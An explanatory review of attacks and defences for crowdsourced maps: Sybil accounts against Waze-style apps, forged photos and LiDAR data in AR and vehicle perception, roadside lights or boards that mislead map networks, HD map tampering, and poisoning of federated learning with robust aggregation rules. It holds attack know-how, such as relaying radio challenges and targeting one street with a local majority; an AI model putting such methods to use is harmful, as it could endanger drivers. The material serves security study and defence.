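SybilRank starts with all the trust at the trusted points. At each step, every account passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of their links, so

new trust of v = Σ over neighbours u of ( trust of u × strength of link uv / total strength of u's links )

After a few steps, the method divides each account's trust by the total strength of that account's links to get its final score. Honest accounts have many routes to one another, so trust spreads among them quickly, but it reaches the Sybil accounts only through the attacker's own phones. If one of those phones has met only one driver, and that meeting makes up a twentieth of the driver's links, the phone receives a twentieth of the driver's trust at each step. That trust is then split among all the Sybil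 accounts behind the phone. The walk has to be short because, after enough steps, every account would have the same final score.

In a radio test with two cars travelling at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the string 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The researchers simulated the graph because they had no suitable public record of who meets whom. They created 10,000 honest users, most of whom met few others, though a few met others very often. They then added 1,000 Sybil identities and ten trusted points. They measured success by AUC, here the probability that SybilRank places a random Sybil identity below a random honest user. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

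When one real phone connected the false accounts to everyone else, the AUC stayed above 0.983 even after that phone had made 50,000 links. Detection remained accurate while the attacker had fewer than 100 phones, and the attacker needed at least 500 phones for the 1,000 false accounts to bring the AUC down to 0.5. When every false account had its own phone, extra links eventually helped SybilRank detect them, because dividing by link strength lowered their scores more than the added trust raised them.

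The false-positive rate depends on how many accounts the operator flags. Wang and colleagues labelled the bottom 10% of accounts as Sybil identities, or 1,100 of the 11,000. Only 1,000 accounts were Sybils, so even a perfect ranking would flag 100 honest users, or 1% of them, and each Sybil missed would mean one more honest user flagged. Guessing would flag 10% of honest users and miss 90% of the Sybils. For an app with 50 million users, 1% is half a million people. The researchers suggest giving flagged newcomers less weight in traffic estimates instead of banning them. The reduced weight would last until the newcomers had made some links, which may take only one trip.

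Smaller groups were harder to detect. With a single real phone in each group, the AUC fell from 0.99 for a group of 100 to 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. Nobody tested a group of three or four, which might be enough to fake a closure on a quiet street. Honest drivers on such streets also meet few others, so their links to the rest of the graph would be weak.

The attack may take less effort than the number of phones suggests. To keep 3,000 Sybil identities while holding the AUC below 0.75, the attacker needed 60,000 links spread over 500 phones, or 120 links per phone. One broadcast can authenticate several phones at once, so phones travelling together could collect links much faster than phones in separate cars. Weckert's 99 phones could have made such links, since they were real and travelled in one handcart.

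The radio challenge is also weak because it proves only that somebody near the broadcasting phone received the string. A real phone could pass the string on to simulated ones elsewhere, and each of those might then gain links to honest users without any hardware of its own. In the simulation, Wang and colleagues treated every account with such links as a separate physical phone, so the cost they calculated holds only if the system prevents this relaying.

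When the researchers published the extended version, they had pointed Waze to the meeting graph and were still discussing security measures with the company. In 2025 Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had adopted any method of detecting or preventing Sybil attacks. Companies may well keep such methods secret, but this is the best public evidence available.

### Movements that give an attacker away

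A less demanding approach is to look for Sybil identities in the location traces an app already collects. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (2022) describes a detector by Gu and colleagues for connected cars, which broadcast their position and speed to one another. They recorded each car's drive as a matrix, with a row for each moment giving the time, location, speed, acceleration and change in acceleration. They reduced the matrix to its two largest eigenvalues, numbers that summarise its pattern, and trained a classifier to separate honest cars from false ones.

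They generated the data with SUMO, the simulator that Söderhäll and colleagues used. The data for another detector in the survey also came from SUMO and contained between 1% and 20% Sybil attackers. The share of attackers greatly affects how useful a detector is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of Sybil identities and wrongly flags 5% of honest users. If 20% of accounts are fake, 83% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 16% if only 1% of accounts are fake.

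Simulated attacks may also be too easy to recognise. Söderhäll and colleagues describe a 2021 detector by Yu that learns with a generative model and assumes that Sybil trajectories are synthetic. An attacker who replayed recordings of real drives would break that assumption.

Some researchers try to trace false identities to the car behind them. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) presents a neural network that examines how identities move and communicate over several moments. In its case study, one car sends a flood of messages under rapidly changing names. After five seconds of data, the model links seven short-lived identities to that car, a connection that a single snapshot doesn't reveal. This one illustrative case doesn't show how often the model would mistake two honest cars for one.

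Similar movement is weak evidence that several vehicles are really one attacker, because cars queuing in ordinary traffic also move alike. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) lists false positives as a weakness of detectors that compare trajectories or neighbouring vehicles. Methods that compare radio signal strength can fail if the attacker has several radios. In another proposal, vehicles vote on which neighbours to trust, but Sybil identities can also vote.

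Independent evidence can expose false reports without establishing whether they came from one person or many. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026) describes a system that compares congestion reported by the mapping company TomTom with traffic seen by more than 200 New York City street cameras in Manhattan. When the researchers injected false congestion into the data, the system detected 91.5% of moderate attacks and about 99% of stronger ones. For streets without a camera, it uses nearby cameras, which gave a usable signal of heavy traffic at 96.68% of the locations tested. That figure measures coverage, and the share of attacks detected on those streets could be lower.

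Unlike any check on phones, the cameras could also expose Weckert's cart, because they would show a street with hardly any cars. But few quiet roads have cameras. In *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks*, Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues take a related approach that uses the physics of traffic to decide which vehicles to trust. The basic idea is that a hundred cars cannot join a queue without first driving along the roads that lead to it.

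### What other proofs cost

The remaining defences ask each contributor for something that is hard to copy.

| Proof | Cost of one more identity to an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A disposable number | A text message, and an account tied to a number |
| Hardware attestation | Another genuine phone | A phone that supports it |
| Signed vehicle credential | A stolen credential or another owner's help | Registration with an authority |
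| Proof of location | Another device on the road, or control of a roadside unit | A record of the journey, plus computing or special equipment |
| Deposit | Money tied up while the account exists | The same amount of money |

Waze has used phone verification with real users, but Wang and colleagues got around it in two ways. They used temporary numbers, and they found that older versions of the app's interface still allowed registration without a code. An operator that adds a check therefore has to stop accepting old versions, which shuts out honest people with old phones.

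They found similar weaknesses in other simple checks. Attackers can buy email accounts in bulk and generate false IMEI numbers, the serial numbers that identify phones. They can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, which would also distract honest drivers. Slight manufacturing flaws in each phone's motion sensors could serve as a fingerprint, but accuracy falls quickly as the number of phones approaches 100,000.

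In hardware attestation, a chip in the phone holds a secret key and signs a statement that the device is genuine. This would stop a script on a server from posing as 1,000 phones. Douceur would count the chip's manufacturer as the trusted authority. But a genuine phone can still report a false position unless the chip also protects the location sensor. Wang and colleagues reject tamper-proof location hardware for Waze because of its cost per user and because it works only if every device has it.

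Carmakers and road authorities could instead issue signed credentials to vehicles. *Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (2019) explains how attackers can get around this in VANETs, which are networks of vehicles that communicate by radio. Anyone listening could follow a car that always signed with the same credential, so each car gets several pseudonyms. A dishonest driver can use them all at once to appear as several cars. Registration also can't stop a driver from stealing identities or borrowing them from friends.

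That study proposes proof of location. A car collects signed evidence from the roadside units it passes, and the sequence forms its trajectory. If one car uses two pseudonyms, both pass the same units at the same times, so they can be recognized as one car. In an earlier scheme of this kind, an attacker who took over one unit could obtain unlimited valid trajectories, and in rural areas, where units are far apart, one car could make several trajectories that looked different. The study therefore requires the car to solve a computing puzzle, which limits how many trajectories it can produce.

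The puzzle brings back Douceur's problem of unequal computing power. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) replaces the puzzle with a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps a computer has to do one after another. A faster machine has much less of an advantage with this than with a puzzle it can divide among many processors. But a machine with 50 processor cores could presumably still run about 50 delay functions at once, each for a different trajectory.

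If the operator requires a €10 deposit for each account, 1,000 accounts tie up €10,000. Douceur's point about testing everyone at once applies here too, because if the operator refunds the deposit after a month but lets the account continue, an attacker can use the same €10 to open a new account every month. The operator could keep the deposit when a report turned out to be false, but honest drivers would then lose money for their mistakes. A business that gains from a false closure may find €10 trivial, whereas somebody who reports one pothole a year probably won't pay it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Söderhäll and colleagues tested deposits.

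### Linked reports and private journeys

Like reputation weighting, most of these defences work better the longer an operator can follow each contributor. Trajectory detectors need location traces, and a meeting graph records which phones were near each other. In Wang and colleagues' design, phones broadcast random strings that keep changing, so other drivers can't use them to recognise a phone, but the server's operator can still see who met whom.

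In January 2026 an Australian security researcher showed how much even voluntary reports can reveal. According to SigmaLive, a Cypriot news site, he collected reports from Waze's public web map, which gave each report's precise coordinates, its time to the millisecond and the user's name. Clusters of morning reports suggested where a user lived, and reports during working hours suggested where they worked. He also linked some usernames to real people, fairly easily when they used the same name on social networks.

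Waze limited how many reports each search returned, but Covert Labs, which published the research, found a way to capture up to 95% of new reports in large cities almost in real time. The method worked in more than 60 countries. The map published usernames by design, so the method didn't rely on a software fault. Waze responded by removing usernames from the public map. On Wang and colleagues' advice, it had already removed usernames and account-creation times from the data the app revealed about nearby drivers, because anyone could use them to recognise the same person on different days.

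If an operator removes names from its public map, it can still link each user's reports internally, so reputation weighting need not become weaker. But removing names makes abuse harder for outsiders to notice. Stevens, for example, could see that the account behind the false roofing picture had uploaded more than 150 other pictures because Google Maps showed its contributions together. The researchers' other suggestion, to publish reports later, would protect drivers' movements but delay every true warning.

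Stopping Sybil attacks can also protect privacy. Before Waze made its changes, Wang and colleagues used 20 simulated devices to follow a simulated car through Los Angeles, and captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent. On a highway, they captured 19 of 20. With more accounts, they could have followed more people at once.

It is harder to protect drivers' privacy from the operator itself. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* describes a scheme for connected cars that lets an authority recognise which pseudonyms belong to one car, but gives drivers no privacy from that authority. An authority could allow each car only one valid pseudonym at a time, so that the car could not appear as ten cars at once. But if nobody could link the pseudonyms afterwards, a driver who passed the same street under three of them in one day could supply all three reports needed to mark it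 as closed.

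## Can false images or sensor data corrupt a learned map?

A contributor can be a separate person with a genuine phone, pass every identity check, and still send a false picture. When software learns a map from pictures and sensor readings, an attacker can corrupt the map just by supplying input that leads the software to the wrong result, without editing any entry.

### From photographs to a shared map

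Augmented-reality apps need a detailed model of a place so that two people looking at the same desk see the same virtual object, or hologram, on it. Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *That Doesn't Go There*, describe this model as a set of points in three-dimensional space, each with a description of what its surroundings look like. They call the points and the holograms together the app's "shared state". Software typically builds and uses such a map in five steps:

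1. It finds features in each photo, which are small distinctive patches such as the corner of a window.
2. It matches features that look alike in photos from different viewpoints.
3. It works out where each camera was and where each feature lies in space.
4. It places the result in common coordinates. Maps that cover more than a small area use the GPS positions that come with the photos.
5. When another device sends a picture, the software matches its features with the stored ones, calculates where the device must be, and returns the holograms nearby.

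The third step relies on geometry. If we know where a camera is, which way it faces and where a feature lies, we can predict the pixel where the feature should appear. The software adjusts all the cameras and features together to minimise

Σ ( observed pixel position − predicted pixel position )²

A small total means that the photos agree with one another, but the operator can't use it to work out where they were taken, because moving, turning or enlarging the whole reconstruction leaves every predicted pixel the same. The fourth step takes the location from GPS data that the contributor supplies. The fifth step similarly assumes that a camera showing a room must be in that room.

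An attacker can combine a genuine photo with a false location, or a false photo with a plausible location. The forgery doesn't have to be perfect. Two honest users never photograph a desk from exactly the same angle, so the software has to accept pictures that differ somewhat from the stored ones.

### False writes and reads in augmented reality

Slocum and colleagues tested three commercial systems using only an ordinary user's permissions. Adding pictures or holograms to the shared map is a write, and retrieving a hologram is a read.

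| System | Area covered | Who can add to the map | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Anchor | A room or small site | Any user | Reads and writes |
| Google Geospatial API | Places in Street View | Google's own collectors | Reads |
| Mapillary, owned by Meta | Worldwide | Any user | Writes |

With Cloud Anchor, the researchers pointed a phone at a picture of a scene on a monitor and placed a hologram in it. A user who went to the real scene could then see the hologram there. They made 16 attempts in each of six indoor and outdoor scenes, and another 16 after adding clutter so that the picture no longer quite matched the scene. These are the totals over all six scenes:

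| Attack | Matching scene | With clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Remote read | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Remote write | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Remote write with a trigger object | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

Remote writes worked in 60 of 64 attempts at an outdoor pool and a barbecue area, but in only one of 32 in a garden. The garden had few flat surfaces, which the system needs to build a map, and honest users had just as much trouble placing holograms there. When the real scene was much darker than the attacker's picture, the success rate fell by about 15–25%.

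The trigger object in the last row was a marked sheet of paper with a spinner on it. The attacker shows it to the camera during the write and later puts it in the victim's surroundings, hoping to control when the hologram appears. The object gave only partial control, since the hologram still appeared about half the time without it. It mainly made the attack more reliable by giving the software more features to match.

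Retrieving content from a map doesn't change the map, but it also depends on the system trusting a claimed location. The researchers placed 23 holograms around a campus with the Geospatial API, then used a fake GPS position and a picture on a monitor to retrieve them from elsewhere. They succeeded every time at the best distance from the screen, but less often as the phone moved further away. They didn't try to change the underlying map, because ordinary users can't add to it.

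Mapillary is the most similar of the three to the crowdsourced street maps described earlier. Slocum and colleagues swapped the GPS data between photo sequences from different places, and Mapillary accepted all 15 false sequences. They report that it checks uploads for basic undesirable content but not whether the pictures match their coordinates. They also edited a stop sign into photos of a street that had none. Mapillary's object detector recognised the sign and put it on the map if it looked realistic and appeared at the right size in at least three photos. This requirement resembles multi-observer confirmation, but one person can supply all three photos.

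Mapillary gave permission for these tests and confined them to an area that only the researchers' test accounts could see. This protected the public, but the tests did not show what happens when genuine photos of the same street contradict the false ones. Mapillary had no public augmented-reality app, so the team built a viewer to show the possible consequences. The viewer displayed a safe-to-dig sign beside an underground gas line.

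Slocum and colleagues tested a defence that uses a depth camera to detect when a "room" is really a flat screen. They collected pairs of colour and depth images with a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset in 15 real scenes and in front of monitors showing the same scenes. A neural network trained on 12 of the scenes reached a recall of 80% and a precision of 84% on the other three. If it rejects one honest user in five and accepts one fake in five, passing the test only quadruples the odds that a user is really there.

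Many phones lack the depth camera this defence needs, and it does little for Mapillary, where contributors can upload photos from a computer long after taking them. The researchers suggest accepting only photos with a watermark that includes the GPS position, which would make it harder to swap coordinates undetected. For fixed sites, they suggest printed QR codes that the owner changes regularly, so that old photos of the room would be rejected. Human moderators could also check uploads, but they would have to live near the places in the pictures. The researchers didn't test any of these proposals.

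### Forged readings between vehicles

In collaborative perception, nearby cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. The shared picture of the road is useful for a fraction of a second, unlike a stored map, but the same kinds of forgery are possible. Researchers have tested a defence based on comparing what honest cars observe.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied cars that exchange readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The attacker controls one of the cars and changes its readings before the car's software signs them, so encrypting or signing messages doesn't help. The attacker can add a fake car or remove a real one, and the forged readings follow the physics of LiDAR, including the shadows behind objects.

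The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulated scenarios. The team also tried them with three real vehicles and Baidu's Apollo driving software, where they led to hazards such as hard braking and collisions.

In the defence, each car shares a simple map that marks every area around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car then makes two checks:

- It compares the maps with one another. If the attacker reports a car in an empty lane, an honest car whose laser beams crossed that lane will have marked it as free.
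- It merges the maps and compares them with the objects its own software has detected. If honest cars see something moving on the road where the software has detected nothing, the attacker may have removed a vehicle.

This method detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%. At a 3% false-positive rate, if one case in 1,000 is an attack, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine.

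The defence needs at least one honest car that can see the spot. One such car is enough to reveal a contradiction, so simulated cars can't outvote it, though they might cause false alarms by contradicting it. The hardest place to protect is a corner that only the attacker's car can see, which is also where other cars would benefit most from that car's data.

More recent attacks are designed to conflict less with honest cars' data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that changes the position and orientation of objects in real time while evading anomaly detection. A small shift leaves most of a vehicle where honest cars see it, so checking which areas are occupied or free may reveal little wrong. The paper proposes a defence that examines individual objects and detects such local changes better.

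### Roads that mislead an honest car

Honest observers can contradict a forged upload because they see something different at the same spot. But if the attacker alters the scene itself, honest observers may all make the same false report. Zhang and colleagues left physical attacks on sensors out of their study, and their comparison would reveal no contradiction if every car were fooled in the same way.

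In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how an altered scene affects one car's online map construction, in which a network such as MapTR draws lanes and road edges as the car drives. These networks tend to draw the two sides of a road alike, even where one side turns off.

To measure this bias, the researchers chose 100 symmetric scenes and 100 asymmetric ones, such as forks and merges. Without any interference, MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric and 19 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric. VectorMapNet, an older network, was more strongly biased toward symmetry, drawing 60 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric and 7 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric.

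One likely cause is the training data, in which only 24% of usable frames were asymmetric. Another is that the network uses each line it draws as context for the others. When something hides the start of a turn, the network can fill the gap with a copy of the opposite edge.

Lou and colleagues exploited this symmetry bias with a bright light or a printed board at the roadside, trying either to hide a turn or to make it seem to start too early. They first simulated both on 100 asymmetric frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and gave MapTR's maps to a path planner. The table compares their attack with a random search that had the same number of tries but didn't use the symmetry bias.

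| Planning failure | No attack | Light: random search / their attack | Board: random search / their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A destination is unreachable | 27% | 34% / 44% | 33% / 44% |
| The path crosses a real road edge | 10% | 22% / 27% | 11% / 21% |

More than a quarter of the scenes had an unreachable destination even without an attack. Using the bias helped most when the attacker wanted to hide a turn. For unsafe paths caused by a light, random search alone accounted for 12 of the 17 added percentage points.

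The physical tests used a car with six cameras on closed roads in an industrial park. MapTR missed the turn in one of eight scenes under normal conditions, in all eight with the light, and in seven with the board. Making a turn appear too early was harder. It worked in three scenes with the light and two with the board. The researchers photographed each scene from a chosen position and fed the images to MapTR, so they didn't test whether the car would have driven off the road. The effect weakens once a car has passed the light or board.

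An attack with a single light or board may fail even when the object is in the right place. According to *TwinIR* (2026), an unaffected road edge can preserve the road's shape in the network's map. The paper proposes attacking from at most two positions to overcome this.

As a defence, Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric frames. Under the light attack, the share of scenes with an unreachable destination fell from 44% to 33%, still above the original network's 27% without an attack. Under the board attack, it fell only to 41%. Unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with the light but rose from 17% to 18% with the board. The researchers tested the retrained network only on asymmetric roads, so it might now draw nonexistent turns on straight roads.

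Retraining would be worthwhile even without attacks, because ordinary traffic can cause the same mistake. In one test, a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of a turn, and MapTR drew the road as straight.

### From one car to the whole fleet

Lou and colleagues warn that a car could upload its false map and mislead every vehicle that shares it. This is an inference, because their experiments measured only the perception of a single car. To reach a fleet's HD map, a false road edge would have to appear in enough cars' uploads, look like the same edge each time, and outweigh the existing map data.

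A light that an attacker switches on for one car would probably fail this test, since later cars would report the turn. A board that stays up all week is more dangerous, because cars with the same network would tend to make the same mistake there. If the server requested data from more cars, it would collect more of the same error.

Using different networks gives only partial protection. When Lou and colleagues designed their attacks against MapTR and tested them on VectorMapNet, the share of scenes with an unreachable destination rose from 58% to 66% with the light and 73% with the board. The share with unsafe paths hardly changed.

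If a false lane did get into an HD map, even a small error could affect driving. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, tested this in simulation with Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system. They widened a 57-metre section of lane at a Tokyo junction from about 3 metres to as much as 5, and measured how far the car's path moved. Their measure was the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when you follow both from start to finish.

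| Lane width on the map | Change in planned path | Change in driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The first extra half metre of lane width moved the planned path by about half a metre, and each further half metre moved it about another quarter of a metre. The later shifts would fit a planner that followed the middle of a lane with one edge in the wrong place. The simulated car was 1.9 metres wide, leaving about 0.55 metres on each side in a 3-metre lane. If the path moved entirely sideways, a car using the 4-metre version of the lane would cross the real lane line by about 30 centimetres.

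At 5 metres the planner produced an unrealistic path and the car stopped, so a larger false change isn't always more effective. But when the researchers extended the lane into the oncoming one and added a false centre line, the car followed that line closely.

Sato and colleagues edited the map directly, so their experiment measures the harm from a false entry, not how easily an attacker could add one. They suggest that attackers might compromise a supplier, edit an open map, or paint false lane markings for survey vehicles to record, but they didn't test these methods. A real car's cameras and LiDAR might correct some of the error, though they would help less in snow or where lane markings have worn away.

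The researchers recommend digital signatures, which let a car verify who issued a map update and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would stop an outsider from altering the file on its way to the car, but they wouldn't stop an operator from signing a map it had built from false observations. The researchers also suggest checking that roads connect properly, but a lane that is a metre too wide can still connect to the next one.

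### Which checks still work when the scene is false?

The natural defence against a forged upload is to collect more observations of the same place from other contributors. If the scene itself has been altered, the operator needs observations that the alteration doesn't distort, or data recorded before it happened.

Adding a different type of sensor can help, but the benefit depends on how the software uses it. Lou and colleagues attacked a network called GeMap when it used cameras alone and when it used cameras and LiDAR together. The attacks didn't interfere with the LiDAR.

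| GeMap's sensors | Unreachable: no attack | Unreachable: light | Unreachable: board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 19% | 36% | 39% |
| Cameras and LiDAR | 15% | 27% | 26% |

The combined network still relied heavily on the cameras. An operator might do better by building a separate map from each sensor and investigating where the maps differ. But LiDAR wouldn't expose a real barrier put in the wrong place, because it would detect the barrier too. It also can't rule out forged uploads, because an attacker who controls a car can fake LiDAR readings as well as pictures.

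Observations at different times of day would expose some altered scenes. In two night-time scenes, the board no longer hid the turn from MapTR because the cameras could barely see the board, although the light could still hide a turn. If cars report a turn every night and miss it every day, something is probably interfering with their view. Both the light and the board still hid the turn in the two cloudy scenes that the researchers tried. A well-lit false sign would fool cameras day and night. For a forged upload, the time of day matters less than whether an honest contributor passes the location at all.

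Older versions of the map help in both cases because an attacker can't change what earlier cars recorded. If a car park entrance disappears or a lane suddenly becomes a metre wider, the operator can hold the change back until it has better evidence. The operator usually has time to do this, since Sato and colleagues report that operators update lane geometry every few days or weeks. But roadworks also remove entrances and widen lanes, so a difference from the old map is only a reason to investigate. The method also fails on new roads, which have no earlier version, and an attacker might avoid notice by making many small changes.

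Physical inspection can settle most of the remaining cases. Somebody at the site can see that the entrance is open, find the board, or ask the road authority whether it put up a sign. Inspecting every change would cost too much, but an operator could inspect only those that would be dangerous if wrong.

An inspector may still arrive too late to see the light, because an attacker can switch it on only when a particular car approaches. Operators could keep the original images for a while, along with the lines the software drew from them, so that a reviewer could see the glare where the turn should be.

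## What can robust training guarantee?

An operator that trains its model by federated learning has no original images for a reviewer to look at. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced this method at Google so that phones could help train a shared model while their owners' data stayed on the phones. Training proceeds in rounds:

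1. The server sends the current model to the contributing devices.
2. Each device works out from its own data how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it makes fewer errors.
3. The device sends these changes, called an update, to the server.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, changes the model accordingly and starts the next round.

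In this way, a fleet of cars could train a network that draws lane lines without uploading pictures of the streets their owners use. Each car would send the server a long list of numbers, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the list that a lane was in the wrong place.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to attack federated learning. In data poisoning, the attacker gives a device false training data, and the device computes its update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly without needing a false image, so checks on images and locations can't detect the attack.

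Averaging offers no protection against a forged update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker who knows the other updates can make any weighted average come out at any chosen value. With n contributors and equal weights, the attacker sends

forged update = n × desired average − sum of the other updates

If five honest contributors send changes to one parameter that add up to 5.0, a sixth can make the average −3 by sending −23.

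### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation combines contributions by a rule that a limited number of false values cannot move far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter k:

gₖ = median( x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ )

The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values, a fraction β at each end, and averages the rest:

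gₖ = sum of the remaining values / ( (1 − 2β) × n )

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The operator chooses f, the number of attackers to allow for. For each update Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

It then applies the update with the lowest score and drops all the others. The score must leave out the most distant updates. Otherwise, one attacker could send an extreme update that moved the centre of the group far away, and an accomplice could send an update at the new centre and get the lowest score.

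Suppose five honest contributors send 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 for one parameter, an average of 1.0, and two attackers each send −10.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −2.14 |
| Median | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 0.87 |
| Krum with f = 2 | 1.10 |

The median can withstand attackers as long as they are fewer than half of the contributors, though the proof by Yin and colleagues requires their share to be below half by some margin. The trimmed mean can withstand attackers up to the fraction it trims from each end, so the operator has to guess their share in advance. Krum requires more than 2f + 2 contributors to withstand f attackers, so it needs at least seven contributors if two are attackers.

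These proofs assume that all honest contributors draw their data from the same source, as if each car saw a random sample of all the world's roads. Krum's proof also requires honest updates to lie close together. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with seven contributors, two of them attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true one must be less than about 14% of the true update's length. In the example, that distance is roughly 25%, so the proof doesn't apply, even though Krum gives a good result. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training nears its end, because the true update shrinks.

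Yin and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits divided among 40 machines. On two of the machines (5%), they relabelled every digit y as 9 − y. A simple model reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it when the server averaged all the updates. Using the median instead raised accuracy to 87.2%, and using the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9%. The poisoned updates had moderate values, so a filter for extreme numbers might have missed them.

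### How far attackers can still push the result

A robust rule limits the damage without preventing it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient, the worst case over all possible updates of

(distance from the result to the honest average)² / (average squared distance of honest updates from their average)

No rule can have a coefficient below f / (n − 2f). With 10 attackers (f) among 100 contributors (n), that minimum is 0.125. Its square root is 0.35, so with any rule, the result can be off by 0.35 times the typical spread of honest updates. With 40 attackers, it can be off by 1.4 times the spread.

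Practical rules have weaker guarantees. Bareilles and colleagues show that with 10 attackers among 100 participants, Krum's worst error is between 1.1 and 2.6 times the spread. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring updates instead of using one, which lowers these bounds to 0.7 and 1.6 when it averages 90 updates. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust.

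A larger fleet doesn't remove the attackers' influence. If each of n contributors has s pieces of data and a share α of them are attackers, Yin and colleagues show that on a standard estimation problem no algorithm's error can shrink faster than

α / √s + 1 / √(s × n)

Adding contributors reduces only the second term. Ignoring constants, if 5% of contributors are attackers, the first term is larger in any fleet of more than 400 cars. To reduce the first term, the operator needs fewer attackers or more data from each contributor, but a car that has passed a junction only once has little data about it.

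### A majority on one street

The proofs count attackers as a share of everyone whose updates the server combines, but an attacker may care about only one street. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contributors are malicious, which is far below the limit for the median, and five honest contributors have observed a particular street. Attackers can choose where to go, so six of them can form a majority on that street while making up only 0.06% of all contributors. If the six agree on a value, the median of the eleven reports is that value. If attackers were instead scattered at random, the chance that six or more of a street's eleven observers were malicious would be about one in two billion.

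Taking the median over all 10,000 contributors would stop the six attackers, but it would also stop five honest drivers from ever adding a new street. The other 9,989 contributors have no data about the street, so their updates would leave any parameter that matters only there practically unchanged. The median change would therefore be about zero whatever the eleven observers reported. To learn about the street, the operator has to let its few observers determine the update.

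A neural network shares most of its parameters among many streets, so the streets are less cleanly separated, but what it learns about rare road features still depends on the few contributors who have seen them.

With five honest observers, the median withstands up to four attackers, while Krum's proof covers only two. An operator that knew 1% of its contributors were malicious and trimmed 1% from each end would trim nothing from eleven reports, because 1% of eleven is less than one report. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested these rules with four contributors, where the median and the trimmed mean are identical because both average the two middle values. Four is also too few for Krum's proof, which requires at least five contributors even for a single attacker.

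*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that excludes updates far from the consensus, and acknowledges that this guarantees nothing once attackers exceed the tolerated share of the fleet. It suggests separately monitoring accuracy trends across the fleet, but one false street on the map would hardly change them.

### Honest contributors who look like attackers

All these rules treat distance from the majority as a sign of error, so they also discount honest people in unusual places. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which every contributor is honest, about half report +1, and the rest report −1. The true average is about 0, but the median and Krum both return either +1 or −1, ignoring half the contributors. A few cars in a snowy region, or in a country that drives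 on the other side of the road, could lose their influence in the same way.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. In the first test, which had no attackers, they made some digits much rarer than others and divided the data unevenly among 20 contributors. In a second test with 25 contributors, five attackers all copied the same honest contributor's update, which gave that contributor's data far too much weight.

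| Rule | Uneven data, no attackers | Uneven data, five copying attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Without attackers, the drop for the median and Krum corresponds to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. A model with 80% overall accuracy can therefore fail almost completely on rare cases. On a map, those might be mountain roads or unusual junctions, where the operator has the least other evidence. The copying attack is even harder to deal with because each copied update is identical to an honest one, so no test of its content could identify it as false. Plain averaging did better than either the median or Krum in both tests.

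Centred clipping keeps every update but shortens those that are far from a starting guess v:

result = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min( 1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖ )

Each contributor can move the result by at most τ/n in one round. Rare honest updates keep some influence, but so do malicious ones, and attackers can push the result by the full τ/n in the same direction every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages of two updates have half the variance of single updates, so rare contributors stand out less. But one attacker contaminates a whole group, so if 10% of contributors are attackers, up to 20% of the pairs are contaminated.

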